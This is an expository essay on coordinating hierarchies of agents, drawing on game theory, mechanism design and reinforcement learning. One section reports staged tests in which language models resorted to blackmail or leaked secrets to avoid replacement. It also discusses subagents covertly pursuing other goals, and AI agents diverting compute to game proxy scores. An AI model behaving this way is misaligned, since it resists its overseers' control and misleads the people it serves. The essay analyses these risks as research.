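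A second lemma shows that near-agreement between the two agents isn't enough either. It uses the traveller's dilemma, in which two players each name one of k amounts. If they name the same amount, both get it. Otherwise, both payoffs depend on the lower amount, with a small bonus for the player who named it and a small penalty for the other. Each player gains by naming slightly less than the other, so the only equilibrium is for both to name the lowest amount. With 99 possible amounts on a scale from 0 to 1, the players' payoffs never differ by more than 0.03, yet at equilibrium they lose 98% of the range. As k grows, collective alignment and the loss both approach 1.

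This matters for trees because sibling controllers often have nearly the same goals. Two divisions of a company, for example, both want it to prosper and differ only over which gets slightly more of the budget, but in some games that difference can be enough.

Small mistakes can also do disproportionate damage. In some games, the only equilibrium among players who make no mistakes gives everyone their favourite outcome, but players who make slight mistakes can end up close to the worst outcome. Once the others have chosen badly, a player gains little by choosing well, so a near-best reply may also be a bad choice. In many other games, small mistakes do much less damage.

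### How much each weakness can cost

The paper combines these results in an upper bound on the principals' average loss, compared with the best outcome available to them:

loss ≤ (4K/n) Σ mᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r[(W₀ − Wₑ) + (1 − CC)(W₁ − W₀)] + R

- n is the number of principals, and mᵢ is how much principal i has at stake.
- IAᵢ is the individual alignment of agent i, and CC is the agents' collective capability.
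- W₁ is the highest average score the agents could reach. W₀ is the lowest they can get at an equilibrium without mistakes, and Wₑ is the lowest they can get with mistakes of the size they actually make.
- r converts the agents' scores into the principals' units, and K is a constant that depends on how we measure distance between preferences.
- R is a remainder that depends on whether the agents' scores reflect how much each principal has at stake.

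The first term is the loss from poor control due to misalignment. The second contains the losses from individual mistakes and from failing to cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma above, alignment is perfect and there are no mistakes, so the entire loss comes from failing to cooperate and equals W₁ − W₀ = 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98.

A separate bound on collective alignment limits how far the best available outcome can fall short of an ideal in which everyone gets their favourite result at once. For the cars, the ideal total is 12 and the best available is 8, because they can't both have the autobahn to themselves.

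The remainder R is easy to overlook. Passenger 1's results range from 2 to 4 and passenger 2's from 0 to 6, but both cars' scores range from 0 to 6. Suppose each car had its passenger's exact preferences, stretched to this scale. An option that took passenger 1 from worst to best and moved passenger 2 halfway down the range would add 6 to the score of passenger 1's car and take 3 from the other's. Cooperative cars would choose it, even though passenger 1 would gain only 2 and passenger 2 would lose 3. So even with perfect alignment and capability, the principals get an outcome that nobody can improve on without hurting somebody else, but it may not have the highest total. The same problem arises when a root adds up satisfaction scores from divisions that each use their own scale from 0 to 10.

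The paper tests the bounds on randomly generated games with roughly ten outcomes each. Raising one of the four measures while holding the other three at 0.9 increased the principals' average welfare in every case. Alignment mattered more than capability, probably because coordination is easy in such small games. The pattern held in games with up to about a thousand outcomes, though the bounds became looser. These tests check the mathematics, but because the payoffs are random, they don't show which of the four weaknesses does the most damage in actual organisations.

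A second set of experiments estimated the measures from samples of play in 100 random games of various sizes. Alignment was much easier to estimate than capability. To judge capability, an observer has to know what the agents could have achieved, and competent agents may never reveal the worse alternatives. The observer also has to watch the agents both alone and together, since an agent that does well alone may cooperate badly, and an auditor who tests each subagent separately would miss this.

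### Loyal controllers in a tree

The agents in a delegation game are all on one level. Deng and Papadimitriou (1999), in *Decision-making by hierarchies of discordant agents*, put them in a tree. The agents jointly solve a linear program, which is a problem of maximising a weighted sum of variables within limits that are also weighted sums. Each agent sets certain variables and has its own objective, and everyone knows everyone else's. Authority has two effects:

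1. Agents higher in the tree set their variables first.
2. Siblings play a game, and if it has several Nash equilibria, they settle on the one that is best for the agent above them.

Deng and Papadimitriou call a hierarchy efficient if it ends up optimising the whole firm's objective, and they give a necessary and sufficient condition for this. They also study how to assign decision-makers to positions so that the hierarchy is efficient, or at least better coordinated.

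The order in which controllers choose can determine how much a firm earns. In an invented example, two division heads share 10 hours of machine time. An hour earns the firm 2 in the first division and 3 in the second, but each head only wants as many hours as possible. If the first head chooses first, that division takes all 10 hours and the firm earns 20. If the second head chooses first, the firm earns 30, the most it can, even though neither head cares about the firm's earnings.

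Suppose instead that the two heads are siblings under a manager who does care about earnings. Any split that uses all 10 hours is an equilibrium, since neither head can take another hour unless the other gives one up. The second rule selects the manager's favourite split, so the firm again earns 30. If the manager favoured the first division, the firm would earn 20.

Authority of this kind helps only if there is a good equilibrium to choose. The two cars have only one equilibrium, with both on the autobahn, so a controller above them would have no alternative to select. If each car had its passenger's exact tastes, there would be two equilibria, worth 10 and 6 to the passengers, and the controller could pick the better one. In a prisoner's dilemma between sibling controllers, the controller above them needs the power to forbid an action or change its payoff.

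Hart and Moore (2005), in *On the Design of Hierarchies*, study a related problem in which people have conflicting ideas for using an economy's assets and a hierarchy determines who has authority. They argue that coordinators should usually be senior to specialists. This agrees with the lowest-common-ancestor argument, which also places decisions about spillovers above the controllers of the affected groups.

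### Hidden information and hidden action

Everyone in Deng and Papadimitriou's tree knows what everyone else wants. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, consider AI systems where agents are unlikely to have this knowledge. One language-model agent, the orchestrator, divides a task among subagents and combines their responses. Rauba and colleagues argue that these systems have the two features that define principal-agent problems in economics: the agent knows things the principal doesn't, and the two have different goals.

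Economists distinguish two versions. With hidden information, the agent knows something about itself or its goods before the deal that the principal doesn't, like the seller of a used car who knows it is faulty. With hidden action, the principal can't see what the agent does after the deal. In the paper's example, a mine owner sees how much gold a miner finds but not how hard the miner works. Hard work raises the chance of a big find from ⅓ to ⅔, so the owner can't tell whether a poor result comes from laziness or bad luck, and a miner on a fixed wage has no reason to work hard.

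Rauba and colleagues apply both ideas to language models. A model that behaves well before its release to win trust is hiding information about what type of model it is. A subagent that covertly pursues another goal during its task is hiding an action. AI safety researchers call these "deferred subversion" and "covert subversion", terms that Rauba and colleagues consider unnecessary.

The orchestrator can't simply inspect each subagent's work, because each subagent has its own instructions, tools and retrieved documents, and its explanation of a decision may not match the computation that produced it. A language model can also take in only a limited amount of text at once, and it tends to lose track of details in long inputs. Checking every step would also leave little reason to delegate.

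Witsenhausen's two controllers share a goal and deceive nobody, but they still do worse because of what the second one can't see. So Rauba and colleagues seem to go too far when they say that this gap in information is not a problem by itself, on the grounds that agents with fully aligned incentives report truthfully. Conflicting goals make the gap harder to close, because an agent that would lose by revealing a fact may not reveal it when asked.

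One objection is that subagents may have no goals of their own. A subagent may exist for only a few minutes, run on the same model as the orchestrator, and have no purpose except the one in its instructions, so it isn't clear what it would gain by shirking.

As evidence of independent goals, Rauba and colleagues cite staged tests in which models faced replacement or a conflict with their assigned goal. Models from every developer tested sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets when they had no other way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. These results show that such behaviour is possible, but Rauba and colleagues also report that it depended on a threat to the model or a conflict of goals, and a subagent summarising a document will rarely face either. They add that it is natural to treat language models as maximisers because developers train them to optimise an objective.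 This is weaker support, since a model trained to score well need not pursue any score once deployed.

The principal-agent reading does not require hidden ambitions, though. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* uses an agent's utility only to describe the preferences its behaviour expresses, and allows that an artificial agent may have no wellbeing. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, lists several ordinary ways an AI agent's measure of success can come to differ from its owner's. The agent may optimise a test score meant only to stand in for the real aim, misinterpret its instructions, or react to a small change in their wording.

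In a tree of controllers, goals can diverge even more simply, because each assignment is itself a goal. A subagent told to get one module of a program past its tests has a different objective from the orchestrator's, and it can damage other modules by pursuing that objective faithfully. So the objection is much stronger against the idea that subagents scheme than against the claim that goals diverge. It also affects the remedy, since a bonus motivates a miner who would rather rest but may do nothing for a subagent that has no such preference. Rewriting the assignment would be a more direct fix.

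### One controller for several firms

If divergence comes from serving too few people, it seems natural to give each controller more of them. Pinter's model includes a test of this idea. Each firm owns some computing capacity, A, and an AI agent decides how to use it. The agent puts an amount a into productive work and diverts the rest, b, to an unauthorised task that improves its proxy score, such as passing an evaluation without solving the real problem. It maximises

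m × profit + ψ log(1 + b/b₀)

where ψ is the weight on the proxy score and b₀ sets its scale. The factor m is the fraction of profit that the firm can expect to keep after a possible economy-wide loss. More diversion across all firms makes that loss more likely and so lowers m, but the loss doesn't touch the proxy score.

In the basic version, each agent serves one tiny firm and treats wages and m as fixed. Pinter then divides the firms equally among N controllers, so that each serves a share α = 1/N of them and adds up its clients' profits and proxy scores. When all the controllers make the same choice and divert something, that choice satisfies

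ψ/(b₀ + b) = m(γY/a)[1 − ℓα + α(1 − ℓ)ea/γ]

The left side is the gain in proxy score from diverting a little more, and the right side is the profit given up. Y is total output, and ℓ and γ measure how strongly output responds to labour and to useful AI work. The sensitivity e is the proportional fall in m for each extra unit the controllers divert. For a very small controller, α is close to 0 and the bracket is 1. A larger client share changes the bracket in two ways.

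The term −ℓα comes from wages. Useful AI work makes workers more productive, so firms compete harder for them and wages rise. A controller with many clients takes into account that diversion holds wages down, which offsets part of the profit its clients lose, so it counts a smaller loss from diversion. If the risk of a common loss is fixed and ℓ is 0.4, a controller that serves half the firms behaves as if it valued the proxy score 25% more, and one that serves all of them as if it valued the score 67% more. Output and wages fall. Workers, whom no controller serves, are worse off, and so are the firms' owners, because profits are a fixed fraction of output in this model.

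The last term works in the opposite direction, because a larger controller also takes into account that its diversion makes the common loss more likely for all its clients. This effect is stronger if ea is greater than γℓ/(1 − ℓ). With ℓ = 0.4 and γ = 0.2, the condition holds if diverting another 10% of the capacity now in useful work would cut the income that firms expect to keep by more than about 1.3%. In that case, a somewhat larger client share reduces diversion, and the workers benefit.

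So outsiders do better under a larger controller when the same event would hurt both them and the clients, and worse when the clients save what the outsiders lose. A higher controller with a wider view therefore won't always correct the errors below it. Even one that serves every firm leaves the workers' share out of its total, and it has more power over wages than any small controller had.

Pinter has no data on how much capacity real agents divert. To get a sense of scale for the version with tiny firms, Pinter asked four language models for plausible values. Their central estimates imply that agents divert 1% to 7% of capacity and that the yearly chance of a common loss is 0.1% to 1.3%. These are guesses about hypothetical software firms, and they don't cover large controllers.

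### When a branch counts as an agent

All these models give goals to individual players but not, in the same sense, to the groups they form. Each car has preferences and makes a choice, but the pair has only a total that an observer can calculate. Deng and Papadimitriou give every controller in the tree an objective, but they give none to the group made up of a controller and everything below it. Pinter's common controller has a combined goal only because the model assumes one.

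This is awkward because people routinely talk about branches as agents. They say that a ministry wants a bigger budget, or that a company wants loyal staff, which is a goal about the company's own parts. A theory that represented a ministry and each of its civil servants with the same kind of mathematical object could express such goals at every level. It could also describe how a group's goals arise from its members' goals, and whether the group treats its members well. Game theory and the economics of institutions describe players differently from the rules or contracts that bind them. Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, comes closer because it describes every level in terms of beliefs.

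A more modest question is when a group acts like a single agent. One test is whether any single goal would make the group's joint choice the best available. Almost any choice is best for some goal, so the test requires the goal to be a weighted average of the members' scores. Suppose car 1 has weight p and car 2 has weight 1 − p. Sending both cars on the autobahn then scores 3, whatever p is. Sending only car 1 there scores 2 + 4p, and sending only car 2 scores 6 − 4p. One of these is always at least 4, so no weights make the equilibrium, where both take the autobahn, the best choice. Each car is a sensible agent, but the pair doesn't act like a single agent that serves both. If they agreed to let car 1 have the autobahn, they would act like a single driver who favours car 1.

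Trees may not need a theory with the same objects at every level. A hierarchy whose three layers do different jobs may be easier to understand with a separate description for each, and a theory of nested agents would have the same gaps as the theory of single agents. Adding up the shares is enough to tell whether a shortcut lowers G. A single-agent description would be more useful for predicting how a whole branch will respond to a new rule, but it would give the wrong answer for a branch like the two cars.

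## Rewards, charges and messages that make branches count each other

The four workers in the first section took their shortcuts because none of them lost anything when another group suffered a loss. Most of the remedies economists and computer scientists have proposed make each controller count the losses it causes others as its own. The remedies differ mainly in what information is needed to calculate those losses, and in whether the people who have that information have a reason to report it truthfully.

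### A charge on each link

When a worker takes a shortcut, its own group gains 4, the sibling's group loses 1, and each group in the other branch loses 2. Suppose the root charges controller A 4 for every shortcut in its branch. A then charges the worker 5, which is the root's charge of 4 plus the 1 that the sibling's group loses.

| | Effect in own view | Charge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker A1 | +4 | 5 | −1 |
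| Controller A | +3 | 4 | −1 |
| Root | −1 | None | −1 |

All three now face −1, the true effect on G, so even a worker who cares only about its own group won't take the shortcut. A deduction from a score works as well as a charge in money if the controller is trying to raise that score.

With the same charges in both branches, the scheme needs these messages:

- Each worker tells its middle controller what its group loses from a sibling's shortcut (1) and from a shortcut in the other branch (2).
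- Each middle controller adds up the second figure for its two groups and tells the root the total (4).
- The root sends each middle controller one charge (4), and each middle controller sends each of its workers one charge (5).

That makes 16 numbers for the whole tree, and the controllers don't have to agree on anything else, unlike in the bounds on full agreement described earlier. In a deeper tree, each controller charges a subordinate the amount it is charged itself, plus the harm to groups in the controller's branch but outside the subordinate's.

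None of these messages includes the worker's gain of 4. If a shortcut were worth 6 to a worker, the worker would pay the 5 and take it, and G would rise by 1. A ban would prevent this, and a root that approved shortcuts one by one would need to know about the 6. The scheme also works for gains that would otherwise be missed. A worker will build the tool that takes 1 from their own group and gives 2 to each group in the other branch if the root pays A 4 for it and A passes the payment on.

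But the scheme depends on accurate harm reports. If B reports a loss of 2 instead of 4, the charge on the worker falls to 3, the worker gains 1 by taking the shortcut, and G falls. B is more likely to overstate its loss, because it loses when A's workers take shortcuts and is charged nothing for claiming a loss of 10. It therefore has a reason to exaggerate until A's workers stop, even if their shortcuts do more good than harm.

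### Paying for other people's results

*Incentives in Teams* (Groves, 1973) describes a conglomerate, a firm whose units affect each other only through the decisions of its head. Each manager knows something about their unit that the head doesn't. Managers who care only about their own unit's result can gain by lying, because a lie may lead the head to a decision that favours the unit. The economist Theodore Groves found a way to remove this reason to lie.

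Under Groves's rule, manager i receives

Rᵢ = vᵢ(d) + Σ v̂ⱼ(d) − hᵢ

Here d is the head's decision and vᵢ(d) is the actual result of manager i's unit. The sum adds the results of all the other units, calculated from their managers' reports (the hat marks a reported figure). The last term, hᵢ, can be any amount that manager i can't affect.

The head chooses the decision with the highest reported total, v̂ᵢ(d) + Σ v̂ⱼ(d). If manager i reports truthfully, this total equals the manager's reward, apart from hᵢ. The head then chooses the decision that is best for the manager, and a false report cannot lead to a better one.

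Suppose the root must decide whether to allow a project that would benefit A's branch by 3 and harm B's branch by an amount that only B knows. The root sets hᵢ to the best result the other branch could get if manager i's branch did not exist. For B's manager, that is A's gain of 3.

| True loss to B | B's reward if the root allows the project | B's reward if the root blocks it | Better for B | Better for G |
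|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 + 3 − 3 = −2 | 0 + 0 − 3 = −3 | Allow | Allow |
| 4 | −4 + 3 − 3 = −4 | 0 + 0 − 3 = −3 | Block | Block |

B can still block the project by claiming a large loss, but it now pays a charge of 3, the gain that A loses. If the project goes ahead, A keeps its gain of 3 but pays B's reported loss, so A has no reason to exaggerate its gain to win approval for a project that does more harm than good.

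This choice of hᵢ gives the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that each agent's payment equals the harm its participation causes the others. In the special case of an auction for one item, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, because the winner's participation deprives the runner-up of the item.

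A's payment can't go to B as compensation, because B could then collect more by reporting a larger loss, as long as the project still went ahead. The money therefore has to go to the root or out of the system. Apt, Conitzer and colleagues (2008) point out in *Welfare Undominated Groves Mechanisms* that these payments reduce the participants' total welfare, and they look for rules that collect as little as possible. *Undominated Groves Mechanisms* (2012) explains that the root can return some of the money, provided that each participant's refund depends only on what the others reported. None of this matters if the charges are just entries in a performance score. Groves similarly notes that the payments can serve as "success indicators" and need not add up to any fixed part of the firm's profit.

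Groves compares his rule with two familiar ones:

- A fixed wage for doing the right thing, and nothing otherwise, ties each manager's pay only to that manager's conduct. But the head has to know what every manager did and what each should have done.
- A salary plus a share of total profit requires only the total. But when one manager makes a bad decision, everyone's pay falls.
- Groves's rule lets the head work out each payment from the reports alone, without knowing how accurate they are. A manager's pay depends on the other managers' messages but not on how well they run their units.

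Profit sharing also gives a weaker guarantee of honesty. *The Groves Scheme, Profit Sharing and Moral Hazard* explains that, if managers don't mind effort, honesty is best under Groves's rule whatever the others report, but under profit sharing it is best only if the others are honest too. A manager who shares profits and expects a colleague to exaggerate may do the same, to keep the head from making a decision that would lower the firm's profit. Groves's rule avoids this because it bases each manager's pay on the results the others report, whether or not those reports are true.

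With profit sharing, a manager who dislikes effort may misreport to change how much capital the division gets and then do less work. A modified Groves rule still makes honest reporting the manager's best choice, at least when there is no uncertainty.

The rule also supplies the payments missing from Groves and Radner's economy, in which a resource manager divides a material among enterprises. Groves interprets each payment as a price for the material an enterprise receives. These prices generally differ between enterprises, and if all the enterprises are alike, the rule works as a quantity discount.

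Two of Groves's assumptions limit how far the rule applies to other trees. One manager's observations must reveal nothing about another's, and the units must not affect each other directly. The four workers do affect each other directly, so the root would have to decide on each shortcut itself, for example by requiring permission. It would then need to hear about gains as well as losses, which the simple charges avoided. A later section uses laboratory tests to examine whether real people behave as the rule predicts.

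### One agent's contribution to the total

Computer scientists who train groups of learning agents have a similar problem, though their agents don't lie. The designer can measure G, but an agent that receives G as its reward can't tell how its own action changed it. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* calls this a signal-to-noise problem. Suppose a tree has 1,000 workers and every shortcut lowers G by 1. If 999 of them each toss a coin to decide whether to take a shortcut, their choices make G vary with a standard deviation of about 16, which obscures the remaining worker's effect of 1.

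The usual remedy is the *difference reward*, which Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020), in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, write in nearly this form:

Dᵢ = G(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − G(cᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

The first term is the global outcome when agent i takes action aᵢ and the others take actions a₋ᵢ. The second is the outcome if agent i had instead taken a default action cᵢ, such as doing nothing, while the others still took a₋ᵢ. Agent i can't affect the second term, so any change in its action that raises Dᵢ raises G by the same amount. In the tree of 1,000 workers, a shortcut scores −1 whatever the other workers do.

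The charges in the four-worker example produce this reward. Worker A1's gain of 4 minus its charge of 5 is −1, which equals G with the shortcut minus G without it.

In that example the harm from a shortcut is always the same, so the charge can be a fixed number. The two routers from the first section need a charge that varies. A packet adds 1 to the total cost of the shared link if the link is empty and 7 if the other packet is already there, while a router's second option always adds 2. With a difference reward, a router that expects the other's packet on the link uses its second option. The total cost is then 3, compared with 8 when both use the link and 4 when both avoid it. Even this reward depends partly on what the other router does. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* notes that it is generally impossible to give every agent a reward that always agrees with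 G and is completely unaffected by the other agents.

According to the same paper, a difference reward agrees with G whatever default action the designer picks, but the choice affects how easily the agent learns. The "aristocrat" version replaces the default with an average over the agent's possible actions, which gives a clearer signal but is harder to calculate. Castellini and colleagues prove that using this version with a common learning method removes noise and keeps the average update the same as with G.

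The difference reward and Groves's rule have the same basic structure: both give the agent the total minus something the agent can't affect. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) lists the VCG payment and the "counterfactual baseline" (the second term above) as counterparts in the two fields. If the default action is to be absent, the difference reward is very close to what the VCG mechanism gives a manager, which is the best total with the manager's unit minus the best total the others could reach without it. The difference reward, however, keeps the others' actions fixed instead of letting them adapt. A bigger practical difference is that Groves's rule uses people's reports and gives them a reason to be truthful, while a difference reward assumes somebody can already calculate G correctly.

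Calculating the second term is the hard part because nobody observes what would have happened. Castellini and colleagues say that the designer needs either the full formula for the reward or a simulator that can replay the situation. When neither is available, they train a neural network to predict the reward.

The final results alone aren't enough to determine each agent's contribution. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) proves this with two small systems. In each, two agents independently produce a 0 or a 1 with equal chance. The first system uses agent 1's output as its result, and the second uses agent 2's. The results look identical over time, yet agent 1 is entirely responsible for them in the first system and irrelevant in the second. A root that receives only branch totals has much the same problem, so the harm reports above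 have to give the loss per shortcut and where the shortcut came from.

For language-model agents, replaying also takes a lot of computation. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) argues that this kind of credit is useful against free-riding, but that the simplest way to estimate it is impractical when every what-if means generating long texts again. Its method reuses existing samples where it can. Such work is still a small part of the field. Only 6 of the 69 papers in *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment in language-model training, are about several agents.

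### Prices for a shared resource

If the spillover comes from competition for something scarce, such as machine time or a common budget, the coordinator can put a price on it. Dantzig and Wolfe (1960), in *Decomposition Principle for Linear Programs*, showed how to find the right prices when the whole problem is a linear program:

1. The coordinator announces a price for each shared resource.
2. Each unit works out its most profitable plan at those prices, ignoring the other units. It reports how much of each resource the plan would use and what it would earn.
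3. The coordinator finds the best mix of all the proposals so far that fits the supply. The new price of a resource is what one more unit of it would add to the total.
4. They repeat this until no unit can propose anything that improves the mix, which happens after a finite number of rounds.

Suppose again that two divisions share 10 hours of machine time, and that an hour earns 2 in the first division and 3 in the second, but this time neither can use more than 8 hours. The first price for machine time is zero, so both divisions ask for 8 hours. The coordinator accepts all of the second division's proposal and a quarter of the first's, or 2 hours. This earns 24 + 4 = 28, the highest possible. An extra hour would go to the first division and earn 2, so the new price is 2.

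At this price the second division still wants 8 hours, but the first breaks even on every hour, so any number from 0 to 8 suits it equally. No price makes the first division ask for exactly the 2 hours left. If the price is slightly higher, it wants none and those 2 hours go to waste, and if the price is slightly lower, it wants all 8, so the two divisions together ask for 16.

This is why prices alone generally can't coordinate a linear program. In Groves and Radner's economy, returns diminished, so each price led an enterprise to choose one definite amount. Here each hour earns as much as the last, so the division wants all the hours, wants none or has no preference. The charge on shortcuts avoids this problem because it leaves the worker at −1, which gives a definite reason to stop.

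The coordinator therefore has to send a quantity as well. In the original procedure, it tells each unit which mix of its own proposals to carry out. Ho and Loute (1996), in *On the Degree of Decomposition in Linear Programming*, recommend a less intrusive message that tells each unit how much of the shared resource it will get and lets it make its own plan. *Hierarchical Decomposition in Linear Economic Models* proposes a different supplement, a hierarchical ordering, which in many problems makes the mixing instructions unnecessary. *Decomposition, Pricing for Decentralization and External Economies* shows that the procedure can also produce internal prices when units affect each other directly, but that often no set of prices will lead divisions that decide independently to the best result for the company.

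Ho and Loute also tested giving the coordinator one combined proposal instead of a separate one from each unit. In the machine example, the combined proposal uses 16 hours and earns 40. The coordinator can only scale it down to 10 hours, which earns 25, so it needs another round to reach 28. On ten practical problems, from electricity supply to forestry, separate proposals took fewer rounds in eight cases, the same number in another, and one extra round in the last. The forestry problem took 16 rounds with separate proposals and 55 with combined ones. A middle controller that adds up its teams' proposals before passing them on may slow the root down in the same way.

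### When nobody can pay for honest reports

Dantzig and Wolfe's procedure assumes that the units report truthfully, and Groves's rule makes them do so only if the head can promise payments that depend on the reports. Many organisations can't credibly make such a promise. *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) assumes that a firm can settle only who makes which decision, and that managers can say whatever they like without penalty, which economists call cheap talk.

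The firm has two divisions, and each needs a decision, such as the design of a product for its own region. The profit of division 1 is

π₁ = K₁ − (d₁ − θ₁)² − δ(d₁ − d₂)²

- d₁ and d₂ are the two designs.
- θ₁ is the design that would suit local customers best, and only the manager of division 1 knows it.
- δ is the need for coordination, meaning how much it hurts if the two designs differ.
- K₁ is the highest profit the division can make.

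Division 2's profit has the same form. Each manager gives weight λ to their own division's profit and 1 − λ to the other's, where λ is between ½ and 1. Headquarters weighs both equally. In a centralised firm, the managers report to headquarters, which chooses both designs. In a decentralised firm, the managers talk to each other and then each chooses one design.

Managers are tempted to exaggerate under both arrangements. Suppose region 1's customers want a car 10 cm longer than average. In a centralised firm, headquarters would set the design closer to region 2's than manager 1 wants, so manager 1 is tempted to ask for 14 cm. In a decentralised firm, manager 2 would not move far enough towards manager 1's design, so manager 1 again overstates the need, hoping that manager 2 will expect an extreme design and move closer to it.

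When coordination matters more, managers are more tempted to exaggerate in a centralised firm and less tempted in a decentralised one. Headquarters in a centralised firm makes the two designs more alike and so responds less to each manager's report, which makes the managers exaggerate more. In a decentralised firm, each manager responds more to the other's report because a mismatch has become expensive, so the other has less need to exaggerate.

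The listeners aren't fooled, since they know how strong the temptation is. What suffers is precision. Managers can credibly convey only a range, such as "a bit longer" or "much longer", and the ranges get wider as conditions get further from average. The division with the most unusual customers therefore communicates least precisely. Alonso and colleagues give formulas for how much of the original uncertainty is left after the managers have spoken. With λ = 0.75, so that managers count their own division three times as heavily as the other, the formulas give:

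| Need for coordination (δ) | Uncertainty left at headquarters | Uncertainty left in the other division |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.6% | 15.1% |
| 1 | 6.9% | 12.4% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 10.3% |

Managers always tell headquarters more than they tell each other, but this advantage of centralisation shrinks as coordination becomes more important. Under decentralisation, each manager decides with exact knowledge of local conditions but puts too little weight on coordination and doesn't know exactly what the other manager will do.

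Alonso and colleagues prove that decentralisation performs better than centralisation, however important coordination is, if λ is below 17/28, which means that managers count their own division up to about one and a half times as heavily as the other. If managers are more biased than that, decentralisation still performs better when the need for coordination is small enough. Centralisation performs better only when both the bias and the need for coordination are large.

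The choice often matters less than this suggests. With δ = 1 and λ = 0.75, the formulas give an average loss of 0.441 for a centralised firm and 0.448 for a decentralised one. Even a fully informed headquarters would lose 0.4, because the regions need different decisions. With completely selfish managers (λ = 1), the losses rise to 0.46 and 0.50.

The result also depends on the two divisions being alike. If one of them decides first, or needs coordination more than the other, then for any given bias, centralisation does better once coordination is important enough. But for any given need for coordination, decentralisation still does better if the bias is small enough. When the divisions differ in size, that holds only if the difference is not too large.

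Two companies illustrate the importance of bias. Before 1918, General Motors gave its division managers a share of their own division's profit, however much the whole corporation earned. It later set up committees where the divisions exchanged information, and a bonus plan that also rewarded contributions to the whole company. Its president, Alfred Sloan, thought the bonus plan did almost as much as the committees to make decentralisation work. BP did something similar in the 1990s, after it split its exploration business into nearly 50 units whose leaders concentrated on their own results. Both histories fit the model, but because each company changed both communication and rewards, we can't tell which change helped.

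### What firm-wide pay costs

If every manager weighed both divisions equally, the bias would disappear, and it wouldn't matter who made the decisions. Friebel and Raith (2006), in *Resource Allocation and Firm Scope*, offer an explanation based on effort for why firms don't achieve this by paying everyone for the whole firm's results.

In one model, two managers can each work hard to find a good investment project. A chief executive gives resources to the better project, but has to ask the managers how good their projects are. If a manager's bonus depends only on their own division's result, a manager with a bad project always claims that it is good, because extra resources improve even a bad project's result. The firm can get honest answers by adding a bonus for the other division's result. A manager with a bad project then earns more by letting the resources go where they will do more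 good.

But that bonus also rewards a manager who made no effort, as long as the other division does well. The firm has to pay more in total to keep both managers working hard. Here is what Friebel and Raith's formulas give for two illustrative cases, in which a good project earns three times as much as a bad one with the same resources:

| Chance that a hard-working manager finds a good project | Arrangement | Output per division | Pay per manager | Left for the owner |
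|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Separate firms | 2.22 | 0.55 | 1.67 |
| 60% | One firm with honest reports | 2.62 | 0.71 | 1.91 |
| 95% | Separate firms | 2.93 | 0.39 | 2.54 |
| 95% | One firm with honest reports | 3.01 | 0.53 | 2.48 |

In the first case, the extra output from shifting resources exceeds the extra pay that honesty requires. In the second, both projects are usually good, so the executive rarely has anything to shift, and the owner would do better to run the divisions separately.

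The extra cost comes from limits on what the firm can put in a contract. If it can pay a manager directly for admitting to a bad project, it can get honest reports without paying more in wages than separate firms would. If good projects are rare, a large bonus when both divisions succeed can also produce honest reports at no extra cost. Software agents that don't mind effort would presumably avoid the free-riding too.

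Friebel and Raith also consider saving the executive's salary by letting one of the two managers allocate the resources. They find that this makes honesty harder to achieve. A manager who reports to an executive doesn't yet know how good the other project is, so honesty only has to benefit the manager on average. A manager who allocates the resources already knows how good the other project is, and must be willing to give them up in each case, including those where keeping them is most tempting.

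## Learning algorithms that build the separation in

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward that depends on what happens. Over many attempts, it learns which action in each situation leads to the most reward in the long run. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, a higher controller learns which subgoals to set and a lower one learns how to reach them. AIhub's *Theoretical remarks on feudal hierarchies and reinforcement learning* (2024) compares this to visiting a friend, where a person first decides to put on their shoes and catch a bus, then works out the individual steps.

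The remedies in the previous section made each controller count its effects on the rest of the tree. Many hierarchical learning algorithms instead reward lower controllers only for following orders and leave the overall goal to the top controller. The result depends heavily on whether the orders leave out anything important.

### Feudal learning

The computer scientists Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton, in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1992), gave this idea its early form. In their system, each manager has absolute power over the sub-managers below, like a lord over vassals. It has two principles:

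- *Reward hiding* means that a manager rewards a sub-manager for carrying out a command, whether or not this serves the level above. A sub-manager that fails to do so gets nothing, even if it happens to achieve what the manager needed.
- *Information hiding* means that each level receives only what its own task requires. A sub-manager doesn't know what task its manager was given, and the manager's superior doesn't know how the manager carried it out. But a manager does need to know whether a command succeeded and how much it cost.

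*Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) defines the worker's reward as 1 if the worker reaches the subgoal and 0 otherwise. It says that the method works well when the two levels are clearly separate.

Reward hiding helps with assigning credit across levels, a problem described in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). A bad outcome may come from a manager's poor goal or a worker's poor execution. Under reward hiding, the worker's reward depends only on execution, so workers can become skilled while their managers are still giving useless commands. Dayan and Hinton also let a manager learn from a command only if every level below had obeyed it. Otherwise, the manager might attribute the results of disobedience to the command.

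They tested the system on a maze of 32 by 32 squares with a hidden goal. They divided the maze into quarters, each quarter into quarters, and so on, with a manager for each area. A manager could order a move north, south, east or west into a neighbouring area, or a search of the current one.

At first, the feudal system took more steps to reach the goal than an ordinary learner without a hierarchy, because it wasted many moves trying to carry out impossible commands. Later it improved much faster. A high-level manager could send the program straight to a distant region without exploring every square on the way. When Dayan and Hinton moved the goal, the system was slow to stop searching the old place, but then it explored efficiently because it could still use what it had learned about getting around. They had made little effort to tune either learner and advised caution in interpreting the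 results.

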